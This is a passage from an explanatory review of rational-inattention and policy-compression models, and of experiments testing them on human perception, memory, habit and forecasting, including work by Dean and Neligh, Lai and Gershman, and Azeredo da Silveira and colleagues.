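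| Numbers | Cost of a mistake | Error rate, mutual information | Error rate, Pomatto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 51 | 1 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 50 or 55 | 1 | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| 50 or 51 | 10 | less than 0.000001% | 1.1% |

With mutual information as the cost, the error rate is the same for both pairs because the probabilities and payoffs are the same. If the agent had to say whether there were more than 50 dots, it would make as many mistakes at 51 as at 90. Higher stakes nearly eliminate its errors because complete certainty about two states takes only 1 bit, whereas certainty has infinite cost under the other measure.

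A POMDP can account for part of this through its sensor. Fox and Tishby penalize information about observations, and similar states can produce similar observations. If the sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the number of dots, even an agent with unlimited capacity confuses 50 with 51 40% of the time, and 50 with 55 11% of the time. But a person can look again or count when the stakes are higher, while an agent with one reading from a fixed sensor cannot lower these error rates. To represent that, the designer would have to let the agent take several readings and decide when to stop.

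A designer could instead use Pomatto and colleagues' cost function. It doesn't depend on how often each state occurs, so the agent would no longer need a default policy. But the simple Gibbs formula would no longer apply, because the cost function compares the agent's behaviour in each state directly with its behaviour in every other state.

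## Tests on human memory and choice

Experimenters can't observe the penalty γ that a person places on each unit of mutual information, so they have to infer it from the person's choices. Suppose someone must say which of two equally likely states holds, and earns r for a right answer. The best accuracy is then 1/(1 + exp(−r/γ)). Every accuracy between 50% and 100% corresponds to some γ, so a single task of this kind can't contradict the theory. A stronger test estimates γ in one task and uses the same value to predict behaviour in another. Some predictions also hold for any γ.

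### Telling red balls from blue

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four experiments with students. Each screen showed 100 balls, each red or blue, and the best answer depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time.

In one experiment, 52 people had to judge whether a screen showed 49 or 51 red balls. They did this for 50 screens at each of four reward levels. The rewards were points that raised the chance of winning $40, because expected utility theory implies that the value of such points is proportional to their number. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula above.

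| Reward (points) | Average accuracy | Price that fits this accuracy (points per nat) | Accuracy predicted from the price at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% | 45 | 99.7% |
| 70 | 72.5% | 72 | above 99.9% |
| 95 | 75% | 86 | above 99.9% |

The theory fails badly if the weight it puts on information processing is the same at every reward. Fitting a separate weight at each reward would match all four accuracies exactly. A model with fixed capacity also fails, because it predicts the same accuracy at every reward.

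The same pattern appears in individuals, which matters because averages can mislead when some people are nearly always right and others guess whatever the reward. Dean and Neligh compared pairs of rewards for each person. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than a fixed trade-off between information and reward predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly more. The broader idea that people weigh attention against reward in some way did much better, with 81% of people showing no significant violation of it.

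Another experiment supports that broader idea more directly. Twenty-eight people chose between a safe option worth 50 points and a second option worth slightly less if the screen showed 49 red balls and slightly more if it showed 51, so they gained little by looking closely. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. On screens with 51 red balls, people now chose the second option 55.6% of the time, up from 28.3%. If their attention had stayed the same, the new option could only have drawn choices away from the old ones. Many attention costs besides mutual information would produce this effect, so it isn't evidence for mutual information in particular.

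The remaining two experiments tested predictions that don't depend on the price. In the first, 54 people earned $10 for a right answer, and the probability of one state rose from 50% to 60%, 75% and 85%. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time when naming that state at even odds. When its probability is 60%, the person should name it more often but still be right 70% of the times they name it. At 75%, the person should stop looking and name it every time.

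Among people who should have stopped looking according to the theory, about 30% always gave the likelier answer, compared with 0 to 13% of the others. The difference was in the predicted direction, but most of the people who should have stopped kept looking. In most cases, those who should have kept looking were right about as often as predicted. However, the comparisons at 75% and 85% used only 10 and 8 people, so they could easily have missed a difference.

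The last experiment varied how many red balls there could be, and 23 people said which half of the range the number fell in. If the cost is mutual information, accuracy should be the same for every number in a half. Instead, accuracy rose by about 3.2 percentage points for each ball further from an even split. This result fits the objection about similar states that economists had raised on theoretical grounds.

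Dean and Neligh got the best fit from cost functions that make neighbouring states harder to distinguish. These functions also replace mutual information with either a nonlinear function of it or a more general entropy.

### Habits

With an optimised default, the theory also predicts which mistakes people make. When two actions are equally good, the Gibbs policy keeps their default odds, so people should favour the one they take more often overall. The weight on information processing cancels out of these odds, so the prediction doesn't depend on its fitted value.

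Psychologists call this approach policy compression. Lai and Gershman (2024) tested it online in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. In their experiment, 200 people learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one block, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people pressed a wrong key for a rarer picture, they favoured the common picture's key over the other wrong key, although both gave the same reward. The effects were small, with average differences of 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations. An optimal policy would choose the common picture's key at least three times as often as the other wrong key, however heavily information is penalised.

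In a second task, one key always earned the reward, whatever the picture, and two of the pictures each had a second key that also always earned it. If using information carries any penalty, the best policy is to press the shared key every time, because it earns the full reward without any information about the picture. People preferred the shared key to the other rewarded key, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. But the mutual information between pictures and keys was only 0.20 standard deviations lower than in a control block where each picture had its own key. This may be because people settled on a key for each picture before they noticed that one key worked for all of them.

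The direction of these effects still helps distinguish policy compression from other models. Lai and Gershman compared it with two standard learning models, one with a separate working memory, and neither of those two predicts a preference for the common key.

The third task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. People's choices then carried less information about the pictures, and people earned less, both by about half a standard deviation. They pressed the common key more often on the picture where it was wrong (by 0.32 standard deviations), but their mistakes on the other two pictures didn't change significantly. A general increase in random errors would have increased mistakes on all three pictures.

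Lai and Gershman argued in 2021 that a simpler policy should also be quicker to carry out, because the brain has fewer bits to read before selecting an action. In the new tasks, people whose choices carried more information did respond more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. The standard learning models predict the opposite.

Memory load had a less clear effect. Lai and Gershman reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned different numbers of pictures. People favoured common wrong keys at every set size, but this bias grew only slightly as the number of pictures increased, and perhaps not steadily.

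Lai and Gershman fitted each model with one set of parameters per person for all three tasks, which is a stricter test than fitting each task separately. But their preferred version lets β change as the person learns. Several versions scored nearly the same on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, so Lai and Gershman chose between them by comparing simulated learning curves with the data. Most people also fell below the optimal curve, earning less than they could have with the information they used. Lai and Gershman suggest that other kinds of repetition, such as motor habits, may partly explain this.

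Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) argue that people also consider how long a decision takes, since a slow choice lowers the reward earned per minute. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025) extends the account to choices among many actions, where people are known to respond more slowly as the number of options increases.

### Forecasts from an imperfect memory

In these tasks the limit was on how strongly actions responded to pictures. Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, limit memory instead, and credit Fox and Tishby with the measure. Their forecaster watches a series of numbers that fluctuate around a fixed but unknown mean. The forecaster sees the current number exactly, but knows about the past only through a noisy memory of what they knew one step earlier.

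The simplest case has independent numbers with variance 1 around the mean, and the forecaster initially believes that the mean itself is near zero, also with variance 1. Let s be the error variance of the forecaster's estimate of the mean. A memory of R bits preserves a fraction λ = 1 − 2^(−2R) of the variance of that estimate. Before the next number arrives, the error variance is therefore

p = λs + (1 − λ)

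The forecaster then moves the remembered estimate a fraction p/(1 + p) of the way towards the new number, and the new error variance is also p/(1 + p).

With one bit of memory, λ is 0.75, and the error variance settles at s = 1/3. However long the series runs, the forecaster moves a third of the way towards each new number. The latest number has a weight of 1/3 in the estimate, the one before it 1/6, the one before that 1/12, and so on. With perfect memory, the weight of the latest number would shrink towards zero as the forecaster learned the mean. The limited forecaster therefore keeps overreacting to recent numbers, even though its memory is the best possible for its size.

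If a fraction ρ of each deviation from the mean carries over to the next step, a forecaster who knows the mean should raise the next forecast by ρ for each unit increase in the latest number. The limited forecaster raises it by

ρ + (1 − ρ)k

where k is how strongly the latest number affects the estimated mean. In the example, ρ is 0 and k is 1/3. Overreaction is the extra term, (1 − ρ)k, which disappears as ρ approaches 1.

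Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues found this pattern in a laboratory experiment, where people overreacted most when the series was pure noise. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues chose the memory limit and the initial uncertainty to match people's one-step forecasts at six values of ρ. With the same limit and uncertainty, they then predicted the overreaction in forecasts 2, 5 and 10 steps ahead, which they had not used in the fitting.

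That check is weaker evidence about memory than it may seem. The predicted response for a forecast h steps ahead is ρʰ + (1 − ρʰ)k, so once the one-step forecasts determine k, the predictions for longer horizons follow. Any theory in which people know ρ and have the same k would make the same predictions. The better evidence for a memory limit is that one pair of parameters roughly matches the one-step forecasts at all six values of ρ.

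Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues found that many combinations of memory limit and initial uncertainty fit the data equally well, so the experiment can't show how many bits people remember. For example, a forecaster with an initial variance for the mean of 10 instead of 1 also moves a third of the way towards each number if their memory holds 2.9 bits.

A forecaster with perfect memory who wrongly believes that the mean drifts would also keep overreacting. If this forecaster also gives the latest number a weight of 1/3, the earlier weights can fall a little more slowly, to 0.19 and 0.11 instead of 0.17 and 0.08. The two explanations differ more clearly when forecasters have the same beliefs and see the same numbers. They would make identical forecasts with perfect memory but disagree with noisy memory. People do disagree, but this is only weak evidence for the memory account because they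 could have different beliefs or respond inconsistently.

*Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024) reports a related bias when people predict which of two symbols will come next. The probabilities are fixed, but people's predictions lean towards the symbol they have just seen. The paper proposes that people choose a belief by trading off closeness to the one Bayes' rule would give against a cost on the belief itself. If this cost rises with precision, people gradually forget old observations. Closeness to the exact belief plays the role that the external cost plays in Fox and Tishby's objective.

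### Simple strategies in a changing world

Forgetting is sometimes right when the mean actually changes. In *The complexity dividend*, Tavoni, Doi and colleagues (2019) asked how much complexity is worthwhile in that case. In their setup, an observer sees numbers from a source whose position occasionally jumps. They compared exact Bayesian inference with simpler strategies, such as averaging a few recent numbers or reporting the latest one, and counted the arithmetic and memory operations each strategy needs.

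Accuracy improved less and less as strategies became more complex. In many conditions, a very simple strategy came within 10% of the exact reasoner's error. The latest number is enough when noise is very low. The long-run average does nearly as well as any other strategy when noise is very high or, for predictions, when the source jumps very often. Complex strategies were useful mainly when jumps were rare and noise was moderate.

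Tavoni and colleagues then asked people to estimate the source's position. One group faced three levels of noise with rare jumps, and the other faced three jump rates with moderate noise. The researchers used each person's answers to measure how far back the person averaged and how flexibly this changed after a jump. Both measures varied across conditions broadly as the theory predicted. This supports the idea that people adjust the effort they put into a belief according to how much they gain from it. The experiment doesn't test mutual information, because effort is measured in operations in the theory, not bits.

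The comparison also evaluates each strategy at its best settings. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, point out that such trade-offs may not apply to people whose strategies perform poorly for their level of complexity.

Parker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Suboptimal human decision-making reflects an efficient information bottleneck on inference*, estimated in bits how much information each person's answers carried about the evidence and about the truth. People used a set of shapes to predict which of two horses would win, or worked out which of two jars a series of beads came from. Many people were on or near the information-bottleneck bound, the most information about the truth that anyone could have for a given amount of information about the evidence. When people had more time to decide, they used more information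 and became more accurate, and they remained efficient.

Being on the bound is weaker evidence for a limited channel than it seems. Parker and colleagues prove that, under conditions common in such tasks, an agent on the bound behaves identically to one that computes the exact belief and then adds ordinary random noise to its choice. The second agent has no shortage of memory or attention when it forms its belief, so researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the limit affects the belief or only the response.

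People who fell short of the bound often used shortcuts, such as ignoring weak evidence or treating all evidence as equally strong. Their answers fitted noisy versions of these shortcuts, and the noise decreased as they used more information, just as it did for people on the bound. But the bound doesn't predict that anyone will use a shortcut, or which one. Parker and colleagues had to identify the shortcuts separately for each task, which gives the account another way to fit behaviour after the fact.
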